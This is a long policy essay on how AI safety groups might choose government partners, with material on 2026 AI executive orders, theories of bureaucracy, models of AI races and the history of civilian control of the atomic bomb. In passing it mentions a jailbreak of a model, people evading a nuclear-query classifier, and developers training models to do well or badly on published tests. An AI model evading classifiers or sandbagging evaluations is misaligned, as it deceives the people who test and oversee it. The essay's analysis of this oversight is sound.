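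Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) explains why large companies might like this arrangement. Executive Order 14409 has officials design the review system "with AI developers" and mentions no other group. It doesn't define the "trusted partners" who get early access, so a leading company can help choose them and may keep smaller rivals out. *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, also critical, calls the order a mistake that prepares the way for licensing and objects strongly to the secrecy of the process. It still counts the order as a fairly major win for officials who care about safety, because almost everything in the May draft survived except the length of the review, which fell from 90 days to 30.

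A narrower version of Abiri's claim therefore holds. At least under this administration, security arguments have helped defeat rules that would bind officials as well as companies. But he makes security arguments himself, warning about cyberattacks and biological weapons. He rejects the talk of winning, and a group can ask the FBI for help protecting model weights from theft without talking about beating China.

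### Did warnings give the government its excuse?

Two days before the June order, Amodei published an essay saying the government should be able to block a model if outside assessment found unacceptable risks. Gyges (2026), in *Did Anthropic Ask For This?*, compares the essay with the order line by line and concludes that Anthropic got what it asked for. On this reading, Amazon's report on Fable 5 was the outside assessment, hacking was one of the four risks Amodei had listed, and the courts were the protection he wanted against arbitrary decisions. In March, during the Pentagon dispute, Takshashila Institution's *The Non-Proliferation Trap* had argued more broadly that if AI really is as dangerous as a nuclear weapon, an elected government has a better claim to control it than a company does.

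The most cited evidence is a Financial Times word count, republished in Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026). In 2026, 5 of every 1,000 words from Anthropic or Amodei concerned risk, regulation or restrictions, compared with 0.6 for OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote "one reaps what one sows" about the order.

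Comparing two companies cannot show much about cause. Anthropic was also selling a model that finds software flaws, which probably explains some of the 128 uses of "vulnerability". Its risk language had already roughly halved since 2023 when the order came. Officials pointed to Amazon's jailbreak, and the administration had been fighting the company for months over military uses of Claude.

OpenAI's case is the best evidence against the theory. On June 26 the company confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release GPT-5.6 only to a limited group that the government had vetted, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). OpenAI had used risk language about an eighth as often and got similar but milder treatment two weeks later.

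Warnings may still have made the order easier to defend. Harvard Law Review notes that Anthropic's complaints about distillation could support Commerce's theory that access is an export. The government's legal case was weak, and a company's statements about its own product are convenient evidence, so a company has reason to attach limits to its warnings. Amodei did ask for protection against political favoritism, but only in general terms. A proposal with more specific limits would have been harder to reconcile with Lutnick's letter.

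### The alternatives and their limits

Khlaaf and Myers West want bodies that include civil society, legislatures and courts to settle how much risk from AI the public will accept, including how many deaths. They admit this can take years or decades, while Hegseth wants new models in use within 30 days. Abiri wants binding rules before release, backed by international agreements.

Courts can act sooner, and lawsuits have already exposed a good deal. The news site The Intercept sued for records of the military's dealings with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI and published what it got (Biddle, 2026, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*). EFF, a digital rights group, filed a brief calling the Pentagon's sanctions on Anthropic unconstitutional retaliation. But the June order lasted 18 days, too little time for a lawsuit to settle whether it was legal.

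Others try to change public opinion. AI Now Institute's *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain* (2026), made with the conflict monitor Airwars, shows how militaries use AI in war. In *The Business of Military AI*, Ayoub (2026) warns that without oversight, the Pentagon's fast spending on new technology endangers civil liberties and lives. Work like this can prompt a senator to ask questions, but neither the senator nor the public will easily learn how a classified system performed.

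None of these routes can find a foreign agent on an AI company's staff. A court can punish a spy the FBI has caught, and a civilian regulator can require locks and guards, but neither knows whom a foreign service has recruited. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) reports that Senator Banks asked administration officials to consider how to protect model weights from Chinese theft. Testing a model for nuclear secrets also requires people who are legally allowed to know them. Even the legislative route often involves the security agencies, since the strongest pending limits on autonomous weapons are in a defense bill from the Senate Armed Services Committee.

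### Degrees of refusal

Refusing to be a partner can mean several things, with very different costs.

| What a group refuses | What it can still do | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Particular uses of its work | Cooperate on everything else | Some contracts, perhaps all of them |
| Agency money | Advise, comment on rules, share methods | Staff and computing time |
| Secrecy | Publish everything and brief any official | Classified test results and threat reports |
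| Exclusive access | Give the same findings to agencies, Congress and reporters | Early sight of models and drafts |
| All contact | Sue, campaign and lobby Congress | Any way to exchange warnings with an agency |

Anthropic refused two uses but otherwise wanted to keep working with the Pentagon. Amodei said the company and the Pentagon had more in common than differences, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic's Pentagon dispute and military AI governance in 2026* (2026). AI Now has not refused all contact either. When Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute and began working with the defense ministry, Khlaaf (2025) welcomed the prospect of scrutiny for military AI but wanted the evaluation kept separate from industry partnerships.

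Turning down an agency's money protects a group from the pressure that sponsors put on defense research centers, and a group with private donors can often do without the money. How much a group loses by refusing secrecy depends on its goal. A group working on nuclear misuse could do very little without classified knowledge, while one studying loss of control can do most of its research in public. Nearly every group loses little by refusing exclusive access, and refusing it addresses the critics' main worry. If officials claim a group's support but ignore its advice, the group can publish the advice.

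Refusing all contact with security agencies is the hardest position to defend, because a group that learned of a plan to steal a model's weights would have to tell the company and the FBI, even if it distrusted the FBI.

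## Can an agency's mission predict what it will do?

Anyone who decides to work with a security agency has to guess how it will behave a year or two later, and many arguments for particular partners base that guess on the agency's mission. By this reasoning, CISA should want software flaws fixed because it does no spying, and diplomats should want agreements because they have failed if they reach none. These missions were little help in predicting that CISA would lose a third of its staff under a president who disliked its former director, or that American diplomats would turn down most of the texts on military AI that other governments offered them.

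Political scientists have argued since the 1960s about how much an agency's job explains its conduct, and their theories can help a partner who uses them carefully.

### Three explanations of the Cuban blockade

In October 1962, President Kennedy responded to Soviet missiles in Cuba with a naval blockade. *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Allison, 1969) explains the choice in three ways.

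Graham Allison's "rational policy" model treats a government as one person who compares the options and picks the best. Under this model, the United States chose to blockade Cuba in 1962 because a blockade was firmer than doing nothing, less dangerous than bombing, and left the Soviet leader, Khrushchev, to decide whether to risk a clash at sea.

In the "organizational process" model, leaders can only choose from what large organizations already know how to do. Kennedy and most of his advisers first wanted a "surgical" air strike on the missiles alone. Air Force planners started from an existing plan for a massive attack and proposed at least 500 sorties. Their manuals also classed the missiles as mobile, so the planners would not promise to hit them all. A closer look the following week showed that moving a missile took six days, but by then Kennedy had chosen the blockade.

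The "bureaucratic politics" model treats the decision to blockade Cuba as the result of bargaining among officials. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara, Robert Kennedy and the president's aide Theodore Sorensen favored the blockade, and the president trusted them more than he trusted the generals and the CIA director who wanted to bomb. Allison sums up much of the model with the saying "where you stand depends on where you sit". When the Navy and the Air Force fought over the B-36 bomber, for example, an admiral called it a bad gamble and the Air Force secretary praised it, as their jobs would predict.

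The model based on routines is probably the most useful for choosing a partner, because it makes fairly definite predictions. Allison expects an agency to do next year roughly what it did this year, and to resist any task that conflicts with its existing goals. Large changes are more likely after a disaster or a long shortage of money, or when a determined leader has extra money to spend. For example, Congress created the Pentagon's test office after rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam.

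### Essence, autonomy and accidents

In *Bureaucratic Politics and Foreign Policy*, Morton Halperin, who was a Pentagon official in the 1960s, traces many foreign policy decisions to compromises between agencies with different priorities. He thought each agency had an "essence", meaning its dominant group's view of what work the agency should do and what kind of people should do it. An agency fights hardest for whatever serves its essence. It is often indifferent to its other duties and sometimes tries to get rid of them. Air Force pilots, for example, cared a great deal about combat aircraft and much less about carrying the Army's troops.

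An agency's essence can therefore differ from its official mission. The NSA's official mission includes both intercepting messages and protecting American systems, but a partner also needs to know whether the interception side or the protection side usually wins when they disagree.

James Q. Wilson argued in his 1989 book *Bureaucracy* that many agency leaders want autonomy more than bigger budgets, contrary to a common theory. By autonomy he meant control over their own work, with few rivals or overseers. The policy consultant davekasten collects some of Wilson's examples in a review of the book. The military services accepted smaller budgets in return for less Pentagon oversight. The FBI did not want money for narcotics cases, because it could never solve drug trafficking the way it could solve a kidnapping. The Agriculture Department tried to give up the food stamp program, which was two-thirds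 of its budget. An agency might turn down funded AI safety work for similar reasons.

Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) raises a different problem, that organizations with strong safety aims still have accidents. Some scholars had argued that organizations could run dangerous technology almost without error if their leaders put safety first, trained people well and added backup devices. Sagan tested this against the record of American nuclear forces and found many close calls. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing a fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off a sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, the alarm was wired wrongly and sent pilots running to nuclear-armed interceptors. Someone stopped them by driving onto the runway and flashing his lights.

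The alarm was itself a safety device. Sagan argued that backups make a system more complicated and can hide faults, and that organizations learn little from close calls when officers conceal them or blame a junior operator. So a favorable mission is better evidence that an agency will try to be safe than that it will succeed.

### A procedure and three tests

These theories suggest four questions to ask about a possible partner:

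1. What does the agency's dominant group see as its essence?
2. Does the safety goal support that essence, threaten it or make no difference to it?
3. Who would gain or lose money or freedom?
4. Who can overrule the agency?

Promotions and protected budgets are better evidence of an agency's essence than a mission statement. The table applies the questions to three cases, using only what an outsider could have known beforehand. Hindsight still makes these tests easier than real forecasts.

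| | Pentagon test office | NSA | Export-control bureau (BIS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essence | Finding a weapon's faults before troops do | Intercepting foreign communications | Deciding who may receive sensitive exports |
| Safety goal | Realistic tests of military AI | Tests of new models for dangerous abilities | Limits on rivals' computing power |
| Effect on essence | Supports it | Supports it for hacking; little effect for loss of control | Supports it |
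| Who gains or loses | The services lose freedom | The NSA gains early access to models; CAISI loses influence | BIS gains authority; chip companies lose sales |
| Who can overrule | Defense secretary; Congress | Defense secretary; president | Commerce secretary; president |
| Prediction | Steady testing, steady complaints from the services, little change in staff | The NSA accepts the role, concentrates on hacking and keeps the results secret | Controls stay and gradually tighten |

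The prediction about the test office's staff was badly wrong. Allison advises caution about any forecast that requires a large budget shift in a single year, but Hegseth removed well over half of the office's authorized posts with one order. The services had had a reason to welcome a weaker test office since 1983, but earlier defense secretaries still left Hegseth an office with 126 posts, so his own views explain the cut better than his position as secretary does.

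The theory better predicted the behavior of the people who remained. They took on more programs each and told GAO's auditors about the strain, much as one would expect from people whose job is to find problems. The office also kept its legal duty to report to Congress, which Hegseth could not cancel.

**The NSA** took charge of classified tests of hacking ability, which appears to match what its mission would predict. But President Trump's order had already limited the tests to hacking and made them classified. Those limits are little evidence of the NSA's preferences unless the agency asked for them, and it is unclear whether it did.

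An agency's mission also doesn't explain why the NSA got the job. CAISI's staff test models for a living and had at least as good a reason to want it, but Trump chose the NSA.

The chip forecast for the export bureau failed most clearly. Under Trump, policy on chips for China tightened, loosened and tightened again while the bureau's mission stayed the same. The president's decisions explain the H200 sales better than its mission does, and the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the November rule on renting chips abroad.

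Routines do explain much about how the bureau carried out these decisions. Officials permitted the H200 sales by switching the chips from one established review policy to another. Commerce Secretary Lutnick targeted Anthropic's models with the same kind of letter that had stopped the H20, though it was a poor fit for a chatbot. Allison warns that an agency's existing programs are often unsuited to the problem it faces.

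### The president chooses the players

These results are consistent with *Are Bureaucracies Important?* (Krasner, 1972), which points out that officials in the Cuban missile crisis often did not take the positions their jobs would predict. McNamara ran the department that would have done the bombing, but he argued against it. Robert Kennedy was one of the most influential people in the discussions, though his job as attorney general gave him no claim to be there. In the debates over Vietnam in 1966 and 1967, the defense secretary wanted diplomacy and the secretary of state defended the military.

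Krasner argues that a president appoints agency heads, decides whose advice to hear, assigns tasks and influences budgets. Agencies can set policy on their own only when he is not paying attention, and even then they try to avoid angering him.

Krasner accepts that presidents have less control over how agencies carry out decisions than over the decisions themselves. Kennedy ordered the Navy to move its blockade closer to Cuba so that Khrushchev would have more time to think. Based on where the Navy boarded a freighter, Allison suspects that the ships stayed where they were, though he admits the record is unclear. Krasner finds Allison more convincing on this kind of problem than on why Kennedy chose a blockade.

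The division between choosing a policy and carrying it out fits all three AI cases fairly well, but those cases are a biased sample. They made the news because a president or a cabinet secretary intervened, and an agency's routine work rarely gets coverage. For example, CISA adds exploited flaws to its public catalog without instructions from the White House, as its mission would lead one to expect. In a sample of ordinary decisions, mission would probably predict what agencies do much better.

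Krasner also objected on moral grounds that if voters blame "the machine" for a bad policy, the officials who chose it escape responsibility. A reformer who blames the Pentagon's culture for the deep cuts to the test office helps Hegseth, who signed the order, avoid responsibility for them.

### The danger of explaining everything afterward

A theory can also seem to work because it is too vague to be proved wrong. Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, complain that it is hard to tell what Allison assumes. They sort possible models into 12 types by whether there is one decision-maker or several, whether multiple decision-makers share the same goals, how rational they are, and how much they know. Allison's routines model and his bargaining model can both fall among the types that have imperfectly rational officials with conflicting goals.

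The two models suggest different remedies when a safety group's proposal stalls. If the agency is ignoring the proposal because it lacks a procedure for handling it, the group should write one. If a rival office is blocking the proposal, the group needs allies, and even a good procedure will not help much.

Bendor and Hammond also argue that many of Allison's hypotheses do not follow from his assumptions, and that several of his hypotheses about routines are logically wrong. A revised edition of Allison's book appeared in 1999, but Bernstein argues in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis* that it left some of the conceptual problems unresolved.

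Wilson's work has a similar weakness. Reason's review, *Getting Down to Details*, faults him for offering almost as many explanations as facts. He would probably have accepted part of the criticism, since he insisted in *What Government Agencies Do and Why They Do It* that government bureaucracies do not all behave the same way. The Regulatory Review's *What Happens in Real Bureaucracies* (2012) describes him as directly attacking attempts to reduce agencies to self-interested budget-seekers. His caution makes his work a good guide to the agencies he studied but less useful for predicting what a new agency will do.

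The NSA case shows how easily the theories, taken together, can explain any result. Halperin's theory suggests that the agency would want to test models because the work supports interception. Wilson's suggests that it might refuse because the work requires cooperating with other departments and answering to angry companies.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, gives a way to check whether an outcome supports a theory:

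$$\frac{P(A \mid E)}{P(B \mid E)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(E \mid A)}{P(E \mid B)}$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are rival theories and $E$ is what happened. Suppose a group thinks that mission and presidential preference are equally likely to explain chip policy. Before the next decision, it estimates an 80 percent chance of tighter controls if mission explains policy and a 40 percent chance if the president's preferences do. If the controls tighten, the odds become two to one in favor of mission. If they don't, the odds become three to one against mission, because the chance of that outcome was 20 percent under mission and 60 percent under presidential preference. If the chance of tighter controls were the same under both theories, the decision would not help the group choose between them.

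The calculation works only if the group writes down its percentages beforehand. Few people who advise on agencies do this, though it would take almost no effort.

### Choosing by mission, statute or officeholder

An agency's mission should matter most in choosing a partner when the project depends on daily work that senior officials will not watch. Staff usually do a task well if they see it as part of their job, but they can do it badly for years if they don't. A group should therefore avoid an office if the group's goal threatens what the staff see as their core mission, even if the current head is enthusiastic.

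When a president cares about a decision, the people in office matter more. In 2026 frontier AI was clearly such a subject, with two presidential directives in one week of June and a task force that reports to the president. But officials leave. If a sympathetic appointee has a one-in-three chance of leaving in any given year, a three-year project keeps its patron throughout only

$$\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^3 \approx 30\%$$

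of the time. An appointee is a good partner for something that can be finished in a few months, such as an order or a contract clause.

Statutes last longer, though they protect an agency's duties better than its ability to perform them. The test office kept its duties but lost most of its staff. CAISI had no statute, so officials were able to rename it and give it an informal boss without asking Congress. A useful statute would set a minimum staff or budget as well as the agency's duties. Even then, Congress can change its mind, as it did when it broke up the Homeland Security office for weapons of mass destruction.

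For most projects lasting more than a year, a group seeking a partner should use mission to decide which offices to consider and statute to choose among them. Who holds the office should mainly affect when the group asks and what it asks for.

Choosing a partner by its mission works less well for loss of control, because no security agency has preventing it as its core mission. Davekasten wonders whether the government should meet new threats, including superintelligent programs, by creating new agencies that want the job, as it did with the Office of Strategic Services in the Second World War. He says he does not know how to get Congress to create them. An easier course would be to make loss-of-control testing a legal duty of CAISI, whose staff already test models and would not have to give up another mission.

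## Telling defensive missions from those that speed up a race

An agency can stick to a defensive mission and still speed up a race, because rivals react to what it does. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy big enough to protect its shipping, but any navy that large could also threaten German colonies and trade. When Germany built up its own fleet, Britain objected that such a fleet could only be meant for attack.

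In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Jervis (1978) uses the British navy to explain the security dilemma, in which many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. A householder who puts bars on the windows alarms only burglars, but governments have fewer measures like that. A safety group looking for a partner therefore needs to know whether a program is closer to window bars, which protect without threatening others, or to the British navy, which did both.

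### When the dilemma is mild

Jervis thinks the severity of the dilemma depends mainly on two things. One is whether defense has the advantage, which he tests by asking if a state must spend more or less than a dollar to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack. Suppose it takes 50 cents. A rival spends an extra \$100 million, the state answers with \$50 million, the rival answers that with \$25 million, and the total never exceeds

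$$\frac{\$100\text{ million}}{1-0.5}=\$200\text{ million}.$$

If it takes \$1.50 instead, every response is bigger than the last and the spending has no natural end.

The other is whether outsiders can tell defensive measures from offensive ones. A state cannot invade another country with forts, while weapons that depend on surprise are almost always for attack. When the two kinds look different, a peaceful state can show that it is peaceful, and it gets some warning if a neighbor starts buying offensive weapons.

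| | Offense has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Hard to tell apart | Arms races and early attacks are likely | The dilemma remains, but all sides can often be fairly secure |
| Easy to tell apart | No dilemma, but attack is still possible | Very stable |

Many measures are hard to classify as defensive or offensive. Anti-aircraft missiles look defensive, but Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without them. Nuclear weapons even reverse the usual labels. Each side holds back because it can't protect its own cities, so a shield over those cities would free that side to strike. A country that secured its networks against AI attacks but kept its own hacking tools might worry its rivals for a similar reason.

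Computer security falls into more than one box of the table. Installing patches is plainly defensive because it doesn't help anyone attack, but searching for flaws is not clearly so, because a spy would run the same search. Attackers may also have the advantage for now. In *The End-State Fallacy*, Dan Lahav, who runs the AI security company Irregular, argues that AI is currently adding to attackers' abilities faster than to defenders'.

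### Building the protection first

Even if nobody can stop a dangerous technology for good, it may be possible to prepare protection before it arrives. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed this in *Existential Risks* (2002) and called it "differential technological development". For example, he wanted governments to promote vaccines and disease sensors and to delay biological weapons.

Bostrom considered technologies that help attack and defense equally to be neutral, except when "responsible" countries develop them. In that case, he welcomed the added superiority over potential enemies. Few defense ministries think their own country is irresponsible, so most could use this exception to approve almost anything.

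Sandberg writes in *Differential Technology Development* that, for the approach to work, the protective technology should act directly on the danger and people should be able to agree on whether it helped. He expects trouble with general-purpose technologies, whose effects are hard to predict, and in situations where one side's gain is the other's loss. His clearest example of success is encryption that a future quantum computer could not break. AI models are very general-purpose, so a program that uses them will usually be harder to judge than an encryption standard.

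Others doubt that protection can be complete enough. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a strategy based on defensive technology would have to work against every weapon of mass destruction, because threats of retaliation do not deter a suicidal terrorist. That is a good objection to relying on defense alone, but it gives little reason to forgo defenses such as vaccines. Vitalik Buterin, a cofounder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, supports defensive technology but says in *d/acc* (2025) that it should not give central authorities more power, a condition that few partnerships with a security agency would meet.

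### A model of teams racing to build AI

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, work out how much safety competing teams would give up to finish first. Their model has four main quantities:

- $n$ is the number of teams.
- $c$ is a team's capability, drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$. A high $\mu$ means that skill matters more than cutting corners.
- $s$ is the safety level a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
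- $e$ is enmity, from 0 (a team does not mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

Each team's score is $c-s$, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability $s$ and causes a disaster for everyone with probability $1-s$. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at $1-e$ and a disaster at 0.

Suppose two teams with enmity $e = 1$ know each other's capabilities, which are 1.5 and 1.3. The stronger team leads by $\Delta = 0.2$. If it chooses safety $s$, the weaker team can overtake it by choosing slightly less than $s-\Delta$, and will do so whenever that leaves it any chance of success, since losing is worth nothing to it. The leader can prevent this only by cutting its own safety to 0.2, and it then wins with an 80 percent chance of disaster. At the same enmity, a leader who is ahead by 1 or more can choose complete safety. In general,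 the leader chooses a safety level of $\Delta/e$, up to a maximum of 1.

To get the overall risk, average over all the leads that chance might produce. With $\mu = 2$, a lead of size $\Delta$ has probability density $(2-\Delta)/2$, so the chance of disaster is

$$\int_0^1 (1-\Delta)\,\frac{2-\Delta}{2}\,d\Delta=\frac{5}{12}\approx 42\%.$$

The same model gives these risks for two teams that know less:

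| What each team knows | Enmity 1, $\mu=2$ | Enmity 0.5, $\mu=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 33% | 56% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 42% |

Ignorance helps because a team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell whether cutting corners would win the race, but it knows that winning carelessly could be a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the danger grows as teams learn more about capabilities. The middle column fits that conclusion, but in the last column, learning the rival's capability lowers the risk from 56 to 42 percent, because some teams discover that they are too far apart for racing to be worthwhile. The paper mentions this exception in its body but not in its conclusion.

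### Where the model may fail

In the model, the best score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck play a part. If $k$ is a state's capability minus its safety, state 1 beats state 2 with probability

$$\frac{e^{mk_1}}{e^{mk_1}+e^{mk_2}},$$

where $e$ is now the mathematical constant and $m$ measures how decisive a small lead is. With a lead of 0.2, state 1 wins 55 percent of the time if $m$ is 1 and 98 percent of the time if $m$ is 20. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge except when the race is highly decisive. Nobody knows how decisive the AI race is.

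Armstrong and colleagues also assume a single finish line, after which only the winner's safety matters. Real developers release one model after another, and a careless company in third place could cause a disaster too. They also respond to one another. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can speed up or pause at any time. Once the better firm's model gets ahead of safety research, a disaster becomes possible, which would end both firms' profits. The firms race if the risk is low and can hold back without outside help if it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, they may do either, and holding back works only if each can quickly see what the other is doing.

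A firm that secretly speeds up from the pace of safety research to its top speed gains a lead of $L(1-g)$, where $L$ is how long its new models stay hidden and $g$ is the pace of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed. If $g$ is one half and models stay hidden for six months, the firm gains three months of full-speed progress before its rival can react. Fudenberg and Koh therefore see value in outside evaluators who work inside the companies.

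These results concern different kinds of news, so they conflict less than they appear to. A leader can become careless on learning that a rival is close behind, but will find it easier to keep to a safe pace if it learns that the rival is doing so. News that a rival is far behind may also ease the pressure to race. Einstein said after the war that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known the Germans would fail to build one. A safety group should probably push agencies to publish safety failures and broken promises, and be more careful about helping them publicize how close behind China is.

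### Six questions about a program

None of these authors offers a checklist for choosing government partners, but their work suggests six questions:

1. Does the program need a lead over a rival to succeed?
2. Would it still help if the rival had it too?
3. Can outsiders see that it is defensive?
4. Who could redirect it? Jervis points out that leaders can't bind their successors to peaceful policies.
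5. What do its managers get rewarded for?
6. Can bad news get out?

The table applies them to five programs that are hard to classify. The entries on rewards are partly inference, as they were for whole agencies.

| | AI Cyber Challenge | Nuclear query classifier | Chip controls | Genesis Mission | Secret cyber benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs a lead? | No | No | Yes, as now used | Mostly | No |
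| Helps if a rival has it? | Yes for patching, less so for finding flaws | Yes | No | Depends on the project | Yes |
| Visibly defensive? | Mostly | Mostly | No | No | No |
| Who could redirect it? | Whoever has the software | Anthropic, NNSA | Commerce secretary, president | Energy secretary, White House | NSA director, president |
| Managers' reward | Flaws found and patched | Sound threat assessments | Keeping technology from rivals | Results, use of the platform | Good intelligence |
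| Bad news gets out? | Yes | Partly | Partly | Barely | Barely |

The AI Cyber Challenge, DARPA's contest for finding and repairing software flaws, does well on most criteria, but someone could keep the part of a system that finds flaws and drop the part that repairs them. A sponsor can reduce this problem by paying for patches that maintainers accept, since a list of unpatched flaws is as useful to an attacker as to anyone else.

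**The nuclear classifier** that Anthropic built with NNSA easily passes the test about rivals, because Americans would be safer if Chinese chatbots also refused to help build nuclear bombs. But full openness would weaken its protection, since publishing the signs it detects would help people evade it. Anthropic could instead publish the classifier's error rates on real traffic, which would let outsiders learn of most failures without showing them how to cause more.

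The word "defensive" is least informative when applied to **chip controls**. The Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy* recounts a Harvard student debate in which the team defending current policy listed export controls among its "defensive measures" while arguing that moving first was the best deterrent. The controls work by keeping China behind, so they fail the questions about leads and rivals.

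They might still reduce the danger. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a country well behind in a race may wait to use a risky technology until it has caught up. But according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, an earlier version of that work found that a wider gap raises the risk when enmity is high and lowers it when enmity is low. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that falling behind led to unsafe development in a game where people repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe options. This is some evidence against assuming that a rival who falls behind will become more cautious, though governments may behave differently from players in a game.

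The controls would serve a very different purpose if the United States and China used them to verify a limit on both countries' training. Neither country would need a lead, and each would want the other to count its own chips accurately. BIS could do this with many of the forms and inspectors it uses for its current policy.

The Genesis Mission shows why a whole agency shouldn't get a single score. NNSA helped build the nuclear classifier, but it also asked companies for AI that would speed up weapons development. The plutonium studies at Los Alamos don't require a lead over Russia or China, while designing new warheads faster is much more likely to prompt a response. Foreign observers see only that OpenAI's models are running on a classified machine at a weapons laboratory, so they will probably assume the models are being used to design warheads faster.

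**Secret cyber benchmarks**, the NSA's classified tests of models' hacking ability, have a defensive purpose that outsiders cannot confirm. It would help everyone if China tested its own models this way. But the NSA's own hackers could also use the results to choose the most dangerous model for their attacks. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a developer could train a model to do well or badly on published questions. The NSA could still publish how many models it tested and how many releases developers delayed as a result. Racing tends to increase secrecy, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), so these figures will probably be hardest to get during a race, when they matter most.

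### A defense that needs a head start

The question about leads can also give the wrong answer, because some kinds of defense need a lead. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) explains that the companies with the most computing power will usually have the strongest models first, and might use them to prepare for the weaker copies that spread later. Anthropic did something like this when it gave Mythos 5 to a small group of organizations that repair software. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) favors giving cyber defenders better access to AI than other people get, but concedes that without more detailed study of the threats it is hard to say how much better.

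It helps to ask which adversary a mission is meant to stay ahead of. Defenders need a few months' head start on criminals, which a developer can provide by releasing a model in stages, regardless of what China does. A lead over criminals is not fully separate from a lead over China, because Chinese intelligence officers are among the attackers that American defenders worry about. Still, a head start that ends when the patches are installed gives a rival less reason to race than a lead the government means to keep forever.

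A group can often negotiate better contract terms on secrecy, rewards and redirection, for instance by insisting on the right to publish failures. It can rarely do much about a program that needs a permanent lead and would do harm in a rival's hands. The group should therefore use the questions about leads and rivals to decide whether to join, and the other four to decide what to ask for. It should ask all the questions again whenever the program gets a new manager or purpose.

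## Civilian or military control of frontier AI oversight

The NSA's secret tests of AI models might worry outsiders less if a civilian agency ran them. Americans similarly argued in 1945 over whether civilians or the military should control the atomic bomb. Supporters of civilian control won, but it brought less restraint and openness than many of them had hoped.

### The fight over the atomic bomb

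In October 1945, Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced a bill that War Department lawyers had drafted. It would have put atomic energy under a part-time commission and a powerful administrator, and allowed serving officers to hold these posts. Many of the scientists who had built the atomic bomb went to Washington to lobby against the May–Johnson bill because they feared the army would control their research. President Truman soon withdrew his support.

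Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill that December that called for five full-time civilian commissioners. In February 1946 newspapers reported that a Soviet spy ring in Canada had sought atomic secrets, and senators then added protections that the military wanted. Truman signed the amended bill, the Atomic Energy Act, on August 1.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the new Atomic Energy Commission the laboratories, the factories and, at first, the bombs. The armed forces got a Military Liaison Committee, which the commissioners had to consult about military uses. The committee could appeal the commission's decisions to the secretaries of war and the navy, who could take the matter to the president. Nearly all information about making nuclear weapons and fuel was secret from its creation unless the commission released it. Anyone who passed it on with intent to harm the United States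 could face execution. The act also barred American officials from sharing most of it with Britain, whose scientists had helped build the bomb.

### Civilian control and 31,000 warheads

Civilian control kept atomic bombs out of military hands for a few years. In 1948 Truman refused to hand them over, saying he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" to decide when to drop one. He began transferring them in 1951, during the Korean War, and by the end of the decade the military held most of them.

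It did not keep the number down:

| Year | 1946 | 1950 | 1955 | 1960 | 1965 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American warheads | 9 | 299 | 2,422 | 18,638 | 31,139 |

The average growth factor per year was

$$\left(\frac{31{,}139}{9}\right)^{1/19} \approx 1.54,$$

so the stockpile grew by about 54 percent a year for 19 years.

Presidents set the production targets behind these numbers after hearing what the military wanted, and the commission built the warheads. In October 1949 its scientific advisers opposed a crash program to develop the hydrogen bomb, and three of the five commissioners agreed, but Truman overruled them three months later. An army-run program might have built even more weapons, but the civilian commissioners could not restrain a president who wanted them.

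The Atomic Energy Commission may have done more for safety. Sandia's engineers were working for it, not for a military service, when they developed the switch that became the coded lock on nuclear weapons.

In 1954 Congress let private companies own reactors and told the Atomic Energy Commission both to encourage the new industry and to license it. By the early 1970s few outsiders trusted the commission to do both. A federal court ruled in 1971 that its approach to environmental reviews made a "mockery" of the law. In hearings that began the next year, engineers from its own laboratories testified that they doubted its rules for cooling a reactor in an emergency. In 1974 Congress split the commission in two, giving licensing to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and research and weapons work to another agency. Congress did this partly because the oil crisis had made it want a single agency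 for energy research.

That conflict of interest had nothing to do with whether the overseer was civilian or military, and AI overseers of both kinds have a version of it today. The Commerce Department and the NSA both test models, but Commerce also promotes American exports and the NSA wants the best models for its own hacking.

### CAISI's voluntary tests

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, can test a company's unreleased model only if the company agrees. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in 2024, and officials have since renegotiated them to fit the administration's priorities, according to Axios. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reports that CAISI can test the models in classified facilities and will study versions with their safeguards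 reduced or removed. Reducing the safeguards helps because testers who have to get past a model's refusals may underestimate what it can do.

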